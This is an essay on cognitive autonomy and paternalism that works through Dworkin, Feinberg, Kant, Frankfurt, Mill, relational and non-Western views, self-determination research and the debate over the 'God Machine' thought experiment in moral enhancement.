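# Cognitive autonomy and the freedom to make mistakes

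## What do autonomy, paternalism and mistake mean here?

Cognitive autonomy means forming one's beliefs, aims and decisions by one's own judgement. John Christman writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, revised 2025) that individual autonomy became a basic moral and political value in the West only in modern times. It is central to Immanuel Kant's ethics and John Stuart Mill's liberalism, and it now comes up in arguments about medicine, schooling, privacy and free speech.

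Many people hold that thinking and deciding for oneself is part of being human, and that this includes being free to choose badly. Others hold that anyone who can tell that a choice is foolish or dangerous is justified in preventing it. Governments act on both views when they let people climb mountains but make motorcyclists wear helmets.

Suppose a woman of 60 wants to put most of her savings into a restaurant, and her adviser correctly estimates that it has an 80 percent chance of failing. Whether anyone may stop her depends partly on what autonomy is, what counts as interfering with it, and whether she is making a mistake.

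### Autonomy as capacity, exercise and right

Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, counted four meanings of autonomy: the capacity to govern oneself, the actual condition of doing so, a personal ideal, and a set of rights. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* (1998) treats the capacity as the basis of the others. The ideal matters least here, since few people if any live up to it. The other three matter more, and a person can have some of them without the others. A woman who lets her brother make all her financial decisions, because money bores her, has the capacity but does not exercise it. If a court then put him in charge of her accounts, she would also lose a right, but her capacity would be unchanged.

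The right in question is a claim-right, which means that other people have a duty, in this case not to interfere. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a closely related idea, political autonomy, as having one's decisions respected and heeded, as distinct from being able to make them.

Christman argues that any plausible account of basic autonomy must include most adults, because legal responsibility and protection against unchecked paternalism go with it. So a person can decide very badly and still be autonomous in the basic sense. Accounts of the capacity for autonomy usually combine two kinds of condition, competence and authenticity. Competence covers reasoning and self-control, such as whether the woman can follow the adviser's figures. Authenticity requires that the desire be her own, rather than one that a landlord produced by flattering her cooking for months.

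Authenticity is the harder of the two to define. Harry Frankfurt influentially proposed that a desire is one's own when one wants it to be the desire that moves one to act. But the landlord's flattery may have produced this second desire too. If the second desire needs a third to make it her own, the series has no obvious end. Some philosophers therefore ask how she came to have the first desire.

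### What "cognitive" adds

If the bank freezes the woman's transfer, it interferes with her freedom of action, because she has made up her own mind but cannot act on her decision. If the adviser tells her that the chance of failure is 99 percent, to frighten her off, she can still choose any option, but she is reasoning from a false figure. The adviser has interfered with her cognitive autonomy.

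Philosophers of knowledge use a related but stricter notion, epistemic autonomy, which concerns belief. Matheson and Lougheed collect several definitions of it in *Introduction: Puzzles Concerning Epistemic Autonomy*. On the most demanding, which Elizabeth Fricker describes in order to reject it, an autonomous person takes nobody's word for anything, so the woman would have to gather the failure rates of restaurants herself. John Hardwig says that if he always lived this way, his beliefs would be crude and uninformed. Thomas Scanlon's less demanding version allows an autonomous person to rely on someone else's judgement if she has her own reasons for thinking it likely to be correct and weighs it against contrary evidence.

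Scanlon's version lets a person take expert advice and still make the decision herself. To defer is to adopt another person's judgement because it is theirs, without being moved by the reasons for it. The woman can defer to the adviser about the 80 percent and decide for herself whether the risk is worth taking. If she defers about that as well, the decision is no longer hers in any meaningful sense. For similar reasons, Hallap doubts in *Cognitive autonomy – a perishing ideal?* that personal autonomy is possible without considerable cognitive autonomy.

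Cognitive autonomy can also be understood as a right, called *cognitive liberty*, to control one's own mental processes without interference. Writers developed this idea over two decades in response to drugs, brain technology and surveillance, according to *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026), which extends it to the design of chatbots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead treats autonomy as a capacity made up of authenticity, agency and competence, and notes that researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy for people's dealings with AI. A finding that a tool "reduces autonomy" may therefore be about a skill, a feeling of control or a right.

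### Paternalism, soft and hard

The standard definition comes from the American philosopher Gerald Dworkin. Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1972), described it roughly as interference with a person's liberty of action for reasons that refer only to that person's own good. He later restated it as three conditions in an entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also called *Paternalism*. One person acts paternalistically towards another by doing something that

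- interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy,
- without the other's consent,
- only because the first person believes it will promote the other's welfare, interests, values or good.

Adding "autonomy" to the first condition makes it cover the adviser's lie, which restricts no movement. *Internal and External Paternalism* also counts interference with a person's decision-making as well as with her liberty. Some cases are still hard to classify. Dworkin asks about a wife who hides her own sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal. She acts for his good and without his consent, but because the pills are hers, it is not clear that she has limited his liberty.

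A person can consent in advance. Odysseus ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore whatever he said once he heard the Sirens, and Dworkin thinks they were entitled to do so. If the woman told her bank last year to refuse any large withdrawal for a restaurant, the bank has a similar justification for refusing one today.

The third condition depends on motive, so the same act may or may not be paternalistic. A bank that blocks her loan because it expects to lose its money is protecting itself, not acting paternalistically. Legislators and judges often have mixed reasons. Dworkin cites the Rhode Island Supreme Court, which upheld a helmet law partly because injured riders might end up living at public expense. He found that reasoning dubious, but it was not paternalistic.

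Ways of influencing a person's choice also differ in how much control they take from her. Informing and advising leave the decision with her. A nudge steers her by changing how options are presented, but keeps every option open and easy to choose, as when an employer enrols staff in a pension plan and lets them opt out. An override replaces or blocks her decision. Dworkin notes that some nudges, such as a warning label on a cigarette packet, do not meet his first condition, so they are not paternalism on his definition.

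Soft paternalism allows interference only when the choice is not truly voluntary. Mill's example is a man about to step onto a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn him in a language he understands, a soft paternalist will hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows the bridge is damaged. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist lets him go. A hard paternalist may stop him anyway, because hard paternalism allows interference even with some informed and voluntary choices.

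The line between them depends on what "voluntary" means, which Feinberg worked out in detail. Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* lists the things that make a choice less than fully voluntary on Feinberg's account: coercion, a mistake about a relevant fact, an emotional state unsuited to clear thought, faulty reasoning, and lack of care. Few real choices are free of all these, so Feinberg asked only that a choice be voluntary *enough*, and raised the standard as the possible harm grew larger and harder to undo. The woman's investment therefore has to be more fully voluntary than the purchase of a coat. A soft paternalist with a strict enough standard can also stop nearly as many people as a hard one. Jason Hanna's *Hard and Soft Paternalism* (2018) concludes that the distinction, though crucial to most opponents of paternalism, is surprisingly difficult to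 draw.

Writers on public policy often use "soft" and "hard" differently from Feinberg. Oliver (2023), for example, calls bans "hard" and nudges "soft". Below, both words have Feinberg's sense.

### Five kinds of mistake

"She is making a mistake" could mean at least five things about the woman and her restaurant.

1. *A false belief about the facts.* Nobody has told her the 80 percent figure, and she thinks most new restaurants last.
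2. *Poor means to her own ends.* She accepts the figure, and what she wants most is a secure income in old age. If failure costs her the whole stake, a one-in-five chance of success has to return five times the stake just to break even on average. Even then she loses everything four times in five. She has not thought it through.
3. *Weakness of will.* She has thought it through and resolved to keep her money. Then she walks round the empty premises with a friend and signs the lease that afternoon, against her own better judgement.
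4. *An end not worth having.* She knows the odds, reasons well and sticks to her plan. Her aim is to make her former colleagues envious for one season, and she ranks that above twenty years of comfort.
5. *A moral wrong.* The savings include money she is holding for her brother, and she spends it without asking him.

The first four choices are imprudent, meaning they are bad for the person who makes them. The fifth is a wrong choice, but it may not harm her, since the restaurant may thrive.

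Or she may not be making a mistake. Perhaps her pension covers the rent, she has wanted to run a restaurant for thirty years, and she would rather try and fail than never try. In that case, she has considered the 80 percent figure and accepted the risk. If the restaurant closes within a year, she will have lost a gamble she meant to take, which is different from having chosen badly.

The first four versions and the harmless one look the same to a bank clerk, because the sum and the forecast are the same. Oliver similarly notes that some people who save little for retirement foresee old age perfectly well but prefer to live in the moment, and concludes that an outsider cannot truly discern who is mistaken about their own goals. His conclusion seems too strong for the first kind, because asking the woman what she thinks her chances are will usually reveal a false belief. It is much more persuasive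 for the fourth kind, where she and the outsider agree on every fact but differ about what is worth having.

The kinds matter because they call for different responses. Dworkin describes three smokers. The first does not know the risks and needs education and warnings. The second knows them and wants to stop but lacks the willpower. Forcing him to stop imposes no good that he rejects, although a general ban would also affect smokers who do not want to stop. The third knows the figures but discounts a distant danger, and in his case one has to show that an honest accounting would change his mind. Likewise, the adviser may be able to correct the woman's false belief with a sentence, and a waiting period could help with the lease she signs in an afternoon. Neither would help with the envious colleagues, where the adviser can argue with her but has no factual error to point to.

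Le Grand (2020), in *Some challenges to the new paternalism*, defends "means" paternalism on roughly the basis that government may save people from failures of reasoning that keep them from achieving their own ends. His earlier book with Bill New traces those failures to limited imagination, willpower, objectivity and technical ability. Acland (2018) replies that people can also reason badly about ends, so the restriction to means does not hold.

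Dworkin had already questioned the same distinction. Everyone would restrain a man who was about to jump from a window because he believed he would float. Dworkin thinks a driver who knows the accident figures but finds seat belts too much bother may be wrong about consequences too, because after a serious injury he would admit the bother had not been so bad. On Feinberg's position, as Arneson reports it, later regret does not have this authority. Young people may know that older smokers wish they had never started and still voluntarily choose to smoke, and that choice belongs to the present self. Predicted regret is therefore some evidence that a person has misjudged her own values, but it settles the matter only for someone who already thinks the later self is the better judge.

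Moral wrongs need separate treatment because there are several reasons to stop them that have nothing to do with the wrongdoer's own good. Stopping the woman to protect her brother prevents harm to another person. Stopping her simply because taking the money is immoral is what philosophers call legal moralism. Stopping her is paternalism only if the aim is to save her from corrupting her own character, and Dworkin calls this moral paternalism.

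### Three claims that people run together

A defence of the woman's freedom often goes like this:

1. Cognitive autonomy is essential to being human.
2. Cognitive autonomy includes the freedom to err.
3. Others may therefore not override a bad choice.

One can value autonomy without valuing the freedom to make mistakes. Moral autonomy in the Kantian sense is the capacity to impose the moral law on oneself. Someone who sees that capacity as the essence of humanity can regard a bad choice as a failure to use it. Robert Roberts and Jay Wood take a similar view of belief, in which autonomy means thinking for oneself *well*, with reasonable guidance from others.

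One can also hold the second without the third. Dworkin finds in Mill the idea that being able to choose is good whether or not the choice is wise, and he agrees that people are entitled to take some very great risks with their own lives. But he argues that rational people would accept compulsory seat belts, and an enforced wait before a suicide, as a kind of insurance against their own lapses. Arneson argues more generally that a right can be real and still give way when upholding it would do great harm and infringing it would do little. A seat-belt rule infringes a right against paternalism far less than a theocracy that dictates every important decision in life. On this view, the woman has a right to open her restaurant, but a law that made her wait two weeks before the money moved might still be acceptable.

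The step from the first claim to the third looks short partly because "autonomy" changes meaning between them. Autonomy as a capacity is plausibly essential to being human, but a bank that blocks one transfer leaves the woman's capacity intact. The bank may violate a right to autonomy, but that right needs its own argument, and defining autonomy to include the right does not provide one. As Arneson says of Feinberg's "personal sovereignty", accepting a whole is not a reason for accepting one of its parts.

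Opposition to overriding people's choices doesn't have to start from human nature either. Mill also argued that when the public interferes in purely personal conduct, it will probably interfere wrongly and in the wrong place. Someone who accepts that argument can think the bank should release the woman's money without having any view about what makes her human.

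## Is thinking for oneself essential to being human?

People who call thinking for oneself essential to being human often combine several separate claims. Dakota Digital Academy's *How AI is Stealing Our Autonomy*, an essay about chatbots, is typical. It divides autonomy into critical reasoning, creative thinking, communication, engagement with the world and free choice. It claims that each of these is essential to human nature, that together they are enough to make a living being a person, and that people who let software think for them will flourish less. A reader could accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

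"Essential" can mean at least four things here:

- Thinking for oneself distinguishes humans from other animals.
- It makes someone a person in the moral sense, with the full set of rights that an ordinary adult has.
- A human being cannot live a good life without it.
- It is an ideal, so that a life with more of it is more admirable, although people can live well with little.

None of these claims follows from the others. For example, cooking probably distinguishes humans from other animals, but nobody thinks a person who cannot cook has fewer rights.

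The claim about the species is plausible if it concerns what is typical. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, point out that bees and robot vacuum cleaners also operate without outside control. They think most animals lack enough control over their impulses and the ability to ask whether a new goal is worth having. But newborn babies lack these abilities too, and they are human. Being unique to humans also wouldn't make the trait worth protecting, since forging banknotes is unique to humans as well. The other three claims matter more to the dispute about bad choices.

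### Kant and Frankfurt on what makes a person

Kant made the best-known argument that self-government makes someone a person. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he held that anyone who can impose the moral law on himself has dignity, so others must not use him merely as a means. A man who gambles away his wages and lies to his wife about it keeps his dignity even though he has used this capacity badly.

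Defenders of independent thought often quote Kant's *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), which defines immaturity as being unable to use one's own understanding without another's guidance. Kant thinks most people are in this condition and have grown fond of it. They rely on books for their understanding, a spiritual adviser for their conscience and a doctor to judge their diet. He therefore treats thinking for oneself as a human vocation, not as something all humans already do. For this reason, he holds that a synod would commit "a crime against human nature" if it bound later generations to a fixed doctrine. He allows that a person may put off their own enlightenment for a time, but not that they may renounce it.

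The freedom Kant asks for in that essay is also narrower than the quotations suggest, because it is the freedom to address the reading public. An officer must obey an order while on duty but may criticise it in print afterwards, and a citizen must pay his taxes but may publish an attack on them. Kant also tells rulers to let people do what they find necessary for their salvation, which comes closer to protecting conduct. Still, someone could agree with the whole essay and let the bank refuse the 60-year-old woman's transfer to her restaurant, as long as she could criticise the refusal in print.

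Frankfurt's account of persons starts from desire rather than reason. *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) defines a person using the idea behind his test of authenticity, which is wanting a particular desire to move one to act. Lecture notes from Pomona College describe his example of a doctor who treats addicts. The doctor would like to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients, but he does not want the craving to make him take it. If he did want it to move him, he would have what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. Frankfurt regards such volitions as essential to being a person. A creature that has desires but no second-order volitions is a "wanton", who doesn't care which of his desires moves him to act.

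Frankfurt illustrates the difference with two addicts. One hates his addiction, struggles against it and loses. The other takes the drug without ever considering whether he wants to want it. Only the first is a person in Frankfurt's sense, even if the second reasons cleverly about where to get his next dose. In his Tanner Lectures, Frankfurt (2005) says that human beings can take themselves seriously because they can step back from their own stream of consciousness and watch it, an ability he considers more primitive than reason or love.

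Frankfurt's account of personhood requires second-order volitions, which are wants about which desires move one to act, and having these takes much less than thinking for oneself. A monk who wants above all to be moved by his abbot's commands has a strong second-order volition. The unwilling addict also shows that a person can lose control of what he does and remain a person, because he does not want his craving to move him. The woman whose bank blocks her transfer also minds losing control, so on Frankfurt's account the bank has not made her any less of a person.

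### Infants, disability and dementia

Frankfurt counts young children and some adults as wantons, people who don't care which of their desires they act on. This matters little for his theory, which is about free will rather than rights. But it is a serious problem for the claim that self-government gives people their moral status, because it implies that these children and adults lack that status.

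The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* describes a problem with basing full moral status on practical rationality, the capacity to govern one's actions by reasoning about how to act. Any human being who never has that capacity would lack full moral status, and researchers could use that person in any experiment for which they may use an animal with a similar mind. Nearly everyone finds this conclusion abhorrent. The moral philosopher Jeff McMahan accepts part of it, and argues that people should treat these humans and animals more alike, mainly by treating animals better. Philosophers also disagree about whether any human beings never have this capacity. Eva Feder Kittay sees no reason to assume so, while McMahan thinks it very likely, because the brain develops gradually and its development can stop at any point.

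Kittay, an American philosopher, writes as the mother of Sesha, who has severe intellectual disability and cerebral palsy. In Kittay's *Equality, Dignity and Disability*, Sesha is 33, cannot speak or walk unaided, and has recently moved into a group home. The home's director saw a carer wheeling Sesha, wrapped in a towel, down a corridor past rooms that male residents used. The director called this an offence to Sesha's dignity and had an equipment room converted to give her a more private bedroom.

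Kittay asks what the offence was. If dignity means having one's choices respected, there may not have been one, since Sesha may not have minded and may be unable to form a view. Kittay thinks the director was right anyway. She writes that "we are all some mother's child" and concludes that dignity comes from relationships of care, both from people's capacity to care for one another and from having been cared for themselves.

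One reply from those who link moral status to self-government is to lower the requirement from reasoning to valuing or caring. Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, argues that many people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things. She is responding to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not the Gerald Dworkin who defined paternalism), who held that people with dementia can no longer form "critical interests", meaning convictions about what makes their lives good. On Jaworska's view, a woman who has forgotten what year it is may still hold such a conviction, and those who look after her should give it weight. This standard includes many people whom Kant's excludes, though it still leaves some people out and may include some animals.

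Another reply appeals to the potential to reason. It works well for infants, who will usually learn to reason. But Feinberg objected that being able to acquire an attribute does not entitle anyone to be treated as if they already had it. Some people with the most severe disabilities also never had the potential.

The third reply is that humans are a rational kind, so every human shares in the status that goes with rationality, including those who are not rational themselves. McMahan finds it mysterious that the features of some individuals should determine how others who lack them ought to be treated. Some philosophers answer that "human being" is not a purely biological term, and that understanding it includes knowing that we give human beings names and do not eat them when they die.

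That answer may be right, but it contradicts the claim it was meant to defend. If Sesha has full moral status because she belongs to a species whose members typically govern themselves, then she has that status without governing herself, so thinking for oneself is not essential to being a person.

Kittay's own account has the same kind of gap. She accepts that a newborn does not yet have equal dignity if nobody in its community would have been prepared to care for it. Martinič reads her as basing moral equality on species membership alone, which would close the gap but make care much less important to the argument.

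The disability objection therefore defeats the claim that self-government is necessary for full moral status. Self-government may still be sufficient, and most disputes about overriding foolish choices concern people who are plainly capable of it. Lacking that capacity also doesn't by itself entitle others to decide everything for someone. Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that a person with less capacity still has a right to take part in governing her life, a principle that disability law increasingly recognises.

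### Mill on human worth

Mill's case is about what kind of life is worth living. In the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), he writes that a man who lets other people choose his plan of life needs no faculty except "the ape-like one of imitation". Mill accepts that such a man might still end up on a good path and out of harm's way, but asks "what will be his comparative worth as a human being?"

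Mill's chapter makes better sense if "worth" means excellence rather than moral status. If it meant moral status, Mill would be ranking people's rights by how independently they live, and Kittay's arguments would count against him. But he calls a person the most important of the works that human life is rightly employed in perfecting. He also restricts his claim about worth to people who have reached "the maturity of [their] faculties", so it does not apply to infants.

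Mill thinks custom deserves some deference because it is evidence of what has worked for other people. But he gives three reasons against simply following it. First, the experience behind a custom may be too narrow, or people may have misread it. Second, the custom may be sound but not suit a particular person. Third, even when a custom is good and suits the person, conforming to it merely because it is the custom develops none of their distinctively human qualities.

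The first two reasons depend on the guide's ignorance, so an adviser with excellent data about restaurants and a thorough knowledge of the woman's character could overcome both. Only the third would still apply to an adviser who was always right. It rests partly on Mill's empirical claim that judgement improves with practice, and partly on the idea that choosing is valuable in itself.

Mill supports the second idea with a thought experiment about machines in human form that could build houses, fight battles, try legal cases and say prayers. He thinks it would be a considerable loss to exchange even the rather stunted people of his own day for these machines. The machines would still get the work done, so the loss must lie in something other than results.

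Most readers will agree that replacing people with machines would be a loss, but it is less clear that the loss is due to the machines' lack of choice. As most people picture them, the machines also do not enjoy the houses or mean the prayers. A villager who marries and farms as her parents did, without ever considering an alternative, has little in common with the machines except that she follows a pattern. A fairer test would compare her with a neighbour who lives an identical life after weighing the alternatives. Many people would find the neighbour's life somewhat better, but far fewer would call the difference "considerable", and some would see none. Mill's argument supports independent judgement as one good among others, but only weakly supports the idea that a life without much of it is a failure.

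### Autonomy that depends on other people

In an interview that Cavalli quotes in *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis dismissed one reading of "thinking for oneself", a mind that takes in nothing from outside, as nonsense and "a philosophical fantasy". Feminist philosophers have developed this criticism in most detail, under the name of relational autonomy. According to Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, who edited an influential collection with that title in 2000, relational accounts share the conviction that persons are "socially embedded" and that their identities form within relationships and under the influence of race, class, gender and ethnicity (quoted in Baumann 2008).

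This could be a fairly modest claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* notes that calling autonomy "relational" may mean only that it does not require self-sufficiency. Kittay imagines a woman with quadriplegia whose mind is unaffected. She needs a carer to carry out almost all her decisions, and she governs her own life to the extent that the carer follows her wishes without imposing other ones. Her autonomy grows along with her dependence. Similarly, most people learn to reason from parents, teachers and friends, and nobody concludes that the reasoning is not theirs. None of this counts against the views of Kant or Mill.

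Some relational theorists go further and hold that other people's recognition is part of autonomy itself. On their view, a bank that treats the 60-year-old woman as incompetent frustrates her plan and also directly takes away some of her autonomy. She may lose more of it if she comes to see herself as the bank does. This strengthens the case against overriding her.

But the same view can also weaken that case. If autonomy partly consists in living free of oppression, then a wife in a strictly patriarchal household isn't fully autonomous, however carefully she has thought about staying. Someone who wants to overrule her for her own good can then say that she has little autonomy to respect. That seems a bad result, because it gives the least protection to the people whom others already overrule most. Lee (2023), in *Relational approaches to personal autonomy*, reviews unresolved disputes among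 relational theorists and concludes that the approach is valuable despite them. The modest version is safer to rely on, because it corrects the picture of people as solitary thinkers without making anyone's protection depend on how her family treats her.

### Confucian and ubuntu thought

Mill knew that not everyone shared his ideal of thinking for oneself, and he spent several pages attacking a Calvinist ideal of obedience. Some traditions outside Europe also value other things above independent judgement, but they don't treat obedience as the whole of virtue.

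Mencius, the Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BCE, wrote that anyone who lacks compassion, shame, a readiness to yield to others, or a sense of right and wrong is not human. His list includes judgement, but it also includes deference and begins with compassion. Confucian writers generally describe a good life through its roles, such as child, parent and friend, and a person gets better at living by filling them well. The *Analects* of Confucius still leaves room for individual thought and will. In James Legge's translation, one passage reads, "learning without thought is labour lost; thought without learning is perilous." According to another, an enemy can capture an army's commander but cannot take away a common man's will.

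Ubuntu, an ethical outlook from southern Africa, is usually summarized by the saying that a person is a person through other people. In *Person and Community in African Traditional Thought* (1984), the Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti gave a strong version of a related view. He argued that people become persons gradually, by taking on obligations in a community, and that the community, rather than any fact about reason or will, defines who is a person. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye thought this went too far. On his "moderate" view, people are communal by nature but also have a capacity for moral choice, which lets them question and sometimes reject what their community values.

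The disability objection is as serious for Menkiti's version as for Kant's, because an adult who cannot take on obligations would never become a full person. But the existence of these traditions has some force as an argument about ideals, because it means that a defender of choice cannot present Mill's ideal as one that people everywhere recognise in themselves. Mill could still be right, since a whole tradition can be mistaken about what is admirable. However, Mencius's list is as serious a candidate for what is essential to being human, and independent thought is at most one of the four items on it.

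### The psychological evidence

Whether people need autonomy to live well is partly a question for psychologists. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, who founded self-determination theory, claim that all people need autonomy, competence and close relationships with others. They count something as a need if people in any culture live worse without it, whether or not their culture values it. People are autonomous, in their sense, when they feel that their actions are their own. The opposite is feeling controlled, which is different from relying on someone else.

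*Rethinking the Value of Choice* (1999), by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, is the best-known evidence against a universal need to choose for oneself. Iyengar and Lepper gave word puzzles to 105 children aged seven to nine in San Francisco, about half of them white and half from Chinese or Japanese families. Some children chose which set of puzzles to do, some had the experimenter choose, and some were told that their mothers had chosen. Iyengar and Lepper counted the puzzles each child solved and measured how long the child kept doing them in free time. The white children solved more than twice as many when they had chosen for themselves as when anyone else had. The Asian American children did best when they believed their mothers had chosen, next best with their own choice, and worst with the experimenter's. In a second study, with a computer game for teaching maths, classmates' choices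 had much the same effect on the Asian American children as mothers' choices had in the first.

The experiment is a serious problem for the view that children everywhere do best when they choose for themselves. But each group had only 17 or 18 children, all of them lived in one American city, and nothing important depended on which puzzles they did. A child who is happy to let her mother choose a word game may not want her mother to choose her husband when she is 25.

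Iyengar and Lepper's finding is also less of a problem for Deci and Ryan than it looks. The experiment varied who made the choice, but not whether the child endorsed it. A girl who trusts her mother may adopt her mother's choice as her own, and work at it more happily than at something she picked without much thought. That would also explain why the same children responded so badly to a stranger's choice.

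Valery Chirkov, Ryan and colleagues tested this distinction more directly in *Differentiating Autonomy From Individualism and Independence* (2003). They asked 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States why they would engage in various individualist and collectivist practices. The possible reasons included outside pressure, guilt, a conviction that the practice was important, and a sense of having fully chosen it. In all four countries, people whose reasons were more their own reported greater well-being, whether the practices were individualist or collectivist. By this measure, a Korean student who defers to her parents because she believes in doing so is more autonomous than an American who insists on making up his own mind because his friends would otherwise despise him.

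A later meta-analysis by Shi Yu, Chantal Levesque-Bristol and Yukiko Maeda, *General Need for Autonomy and Subjective Well-Being* (2018), combined 36 samples from the United States and East Asia, with nearly 13,000 people. Felt autonomy correlated with well-being at about 0.46, and the two regions did not differ significantly. This means the two measures share roughly a fifth of their variation, which is a lot for questionnaire research.

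The main weakness of both studies is that they correlate people's reports of their own autonomy with their reports of their own happiness. Cheerful people may be more inclined to feel that their actions are their own. The findings are consistent with a universal need for autonomy, and they make it hard to dismiss felt autonomy as a Western preference, but they cannot show how much worse people's lives go when others take a decision away from them.

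People can feel that they have made a decision when they have not. Cavalli describes an experiment at Lund University in Sweden in which people picked the face they found more attractive, and the experimenter then secretly handed them one they had not picked. Most did not notice and explained why they had chosen it. Laitinen and Sahlgren accordingly distinguish the sense of autonomy from autonomy itself.

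The difference matters for the woman with the restaurant. If her adviser argues with her honestly and she changes her mind, she has done her own thinking and will probably feel that she has. If the bank blocks the transfer, she will feel controlled, and the psychological evidence gives some reason to expect that this will hurt her. But if the adviser arranges the figures so skilfully that she drops the plan and believes the decision was her own, a questionnaire on felt autonomy would probably record no loss. Mill would say that she had lost something important, but he would have to defend that as a claim about what is valuable, because her answers would not show it.

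## Is a person who cannot choose wrongly still free?

According to John Harris, a British philosopher of medical ethics, a person who could only choose well would have lost something important, however good her choices were. Harris's *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010) criticises proposals to make people morally better with drugs or brain technology. He borrows a phrase from John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says that he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". As Harris reads this, God could have made it impossible for people to do wrong, but not while leaving them free. His argument runs roughly as follows:

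1. A person is autonomous only if she is free to choose wrongly as well as rightly.
2. Doing right is a virtue only if she could have done wrong. As Harris puts it, "There is no virtue in doing what you must."
3. Some interventions in the brain would make wrongdoing impossible.
4. Those interventions would therefore take away autonomy and virtue, at least in the matters they covered.
5. Freedom is as precious as life, and perhaps more so.
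6. People should therefore refuse such interventions, even if more wrongdoing is the price.

Premises 1 and 2 are about what freedom and virtue require, and premise 5 is about how much freedom is worth. Religious believers use a similar argument to explain why a good God allows evil, and it also needs both kinds of premise. If freedom required the possibility of evil but was not worth much, God would have had little reason to grant it.

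### The God Machine

Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson replied in 2012 with a thought experiment about a computer they called the God Machine. In the original story, as Pastwa describes it in *The God Machine*, genetically modified neurons emit light signals, which an optical network passes to self-improving computers. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, say the machine monitors everyone's mental states and can alter them within nanoseconds without anyone noticing. If someone is about to decide, or has just decided, to commit murder, torture or rape, the machine makes them change their mind or forget the idea. It ignores lesser wrongs such as petty theft and tax evasion.

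Savulescu, Douglas and Persson, in *Autonomy and the Ethics of Biological Behaviour Modification*, describe a variant set in 2100, in which the government intervenes through phones implanted in people's earlobes. It stops only acts that would have sent someone to prison, so the prisons close. A would-be murderer never learns that anyone interfered, because she thinks she changed her own mind.

Persson and Savulescu don't expect anyone to build the machine in the foreseeable future, if ever. They want to know whether anything justifies most people's dislike of the idea.

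### Frankfurt's standby intervener

Those who think a person who cannot choose wrongly can still be free begin by denying that freedom needs alternatives. They rely on a case from Harry Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), which Diéguez and Véliz (2017) summarise in *Would Moral Enhancement Limit Freedom?*. Jones decides to shoot Smith. Black also wants Smith dead, and has secretly arranged to manipulate Jones into shooting if Jones hesitates. Jones doesn't hesitate, and shoots Smith for his own reasons. He could not have avoided shooting Smith, yet he seems fully to blame, because Black never intervened.

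Persson and Savulescu reverse the case by imagining a mechanism in your brain that would force you to decide rightly if you started to decide wrongly. You weigh the reasons and decide rightly on your own, so the mechanism stays idle. They think you deserve as much praise as someone without the mechanism, because praise depends on how you actually reached the decision.

A common objection is that Jones did have an alternative, since he could have hesitated. The philosopher John Martin Fischer calls this a "flicker of freedom" and thinks it too slight to explain why Jones is responsible. The God Machine leaves people a similar flicker, because a man can still come close to deciding on murder. Fischer seems right that this is not worth much, and it certainly isn't the freedom Harris wants to keep.

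Harris compares the case to being in a room that you do not know is locked. You may be happy to stay, but you are not free to leave. Persson and Savulescu reply that you still stay freely, because you deliberate exactly as you would have if the door had been unlocked. They add a version in which you do not know whether the door is locked and do not check, because you want to stay anyway. They say it would be peculiar if whether you stayed freely depended on a fact that you freely chose not to find out.

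Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, replies by citing John Locke's seventeenth-century example of a man in a locked room. Locke held that the man stays voluntarily but "is not at liberty not to stay". This description seems correct, and it partly supports each side. The man can be responsible for staying because it is his own doing, but he still lacks the freedom to leave. Frankfurt's case is therefore good evidence against premise 2, which concerns virtue, but much weaker evidence against premise 1.

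Harris also objected that Persson and Savulescu would have to give up the principle that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what she is unable to do. But their view seems consistent with that principle, because they claim only that a person in a locked room could have a duty to stay, which she is able to do even though she can't leave.

### People who never trigger the machine

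Savulescu and Persson argued in 2012 that the God Machine, an imagined device that would alter a person's decision to commit murder, would not infringe the freedom of anyone who chose to act morally. Most people never come close to committing a murder, so the machine would never alter their decisions.

Harris disagrees. Suppose someone has secretly cancelled your passport. You are proud of it and reassured by it, but if you tried to board a plane, the staff would turn you back. Harris thinks it would be odd to say you suffer no harm as long as you never travel. Or suppose the God Machine wiped out his knowledge of Italian while he slept. He would have lost something even if he never tried to speak it afterwards.

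These examples are convincing, but they involve options that people are glad to have. Someone who has never wanted to torture anyone takes no comfort from being able to. So the God Machine does remove a freedom from people who never trigger it, but most of them have no use for that freedom, which makes the machine much less bad than one that cancelled passports.

Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, objects to the power behind the God Machine rather than to the options it removes. He draws on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who imagines a slave with a kind master. The master could thwart any of the slave's plans but happens never to do so. Pettit says most people would still call the slave unfree, because he lives at the master's mercy. Sparrow thinks people under the God Machine are in the same position, since whatever can alter a decision to murder can alter any other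 decision. He concludes that the machine removes their freedom altogether.

"Altogether" is too strong. Police officers have enough force to stop most people from doing most things, but people in a decently governed country are not their slaves, because courts enforce rules that limit what officers may do. Persson and Savulescu suggest similar limits for the machine. An elected assembly would regularly review which acts the machine prevented, but killing and torturing innocent people would always be forbidden, and some other acts would always be permitted. If members were about to vote to change these permanent rules, the machine would change their minds.

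This arrangement would stop a government from adding ordinary dissent to the forbidden list if someone had put dissent on the permanently permitted list at the start. But nobody could ever correct a mistake in the permanent lists, and the machine would control the people who are supposed to supervise it. Sparrow's worry is therefore reasonable, although it depends on who controls the machine and what limits they face.

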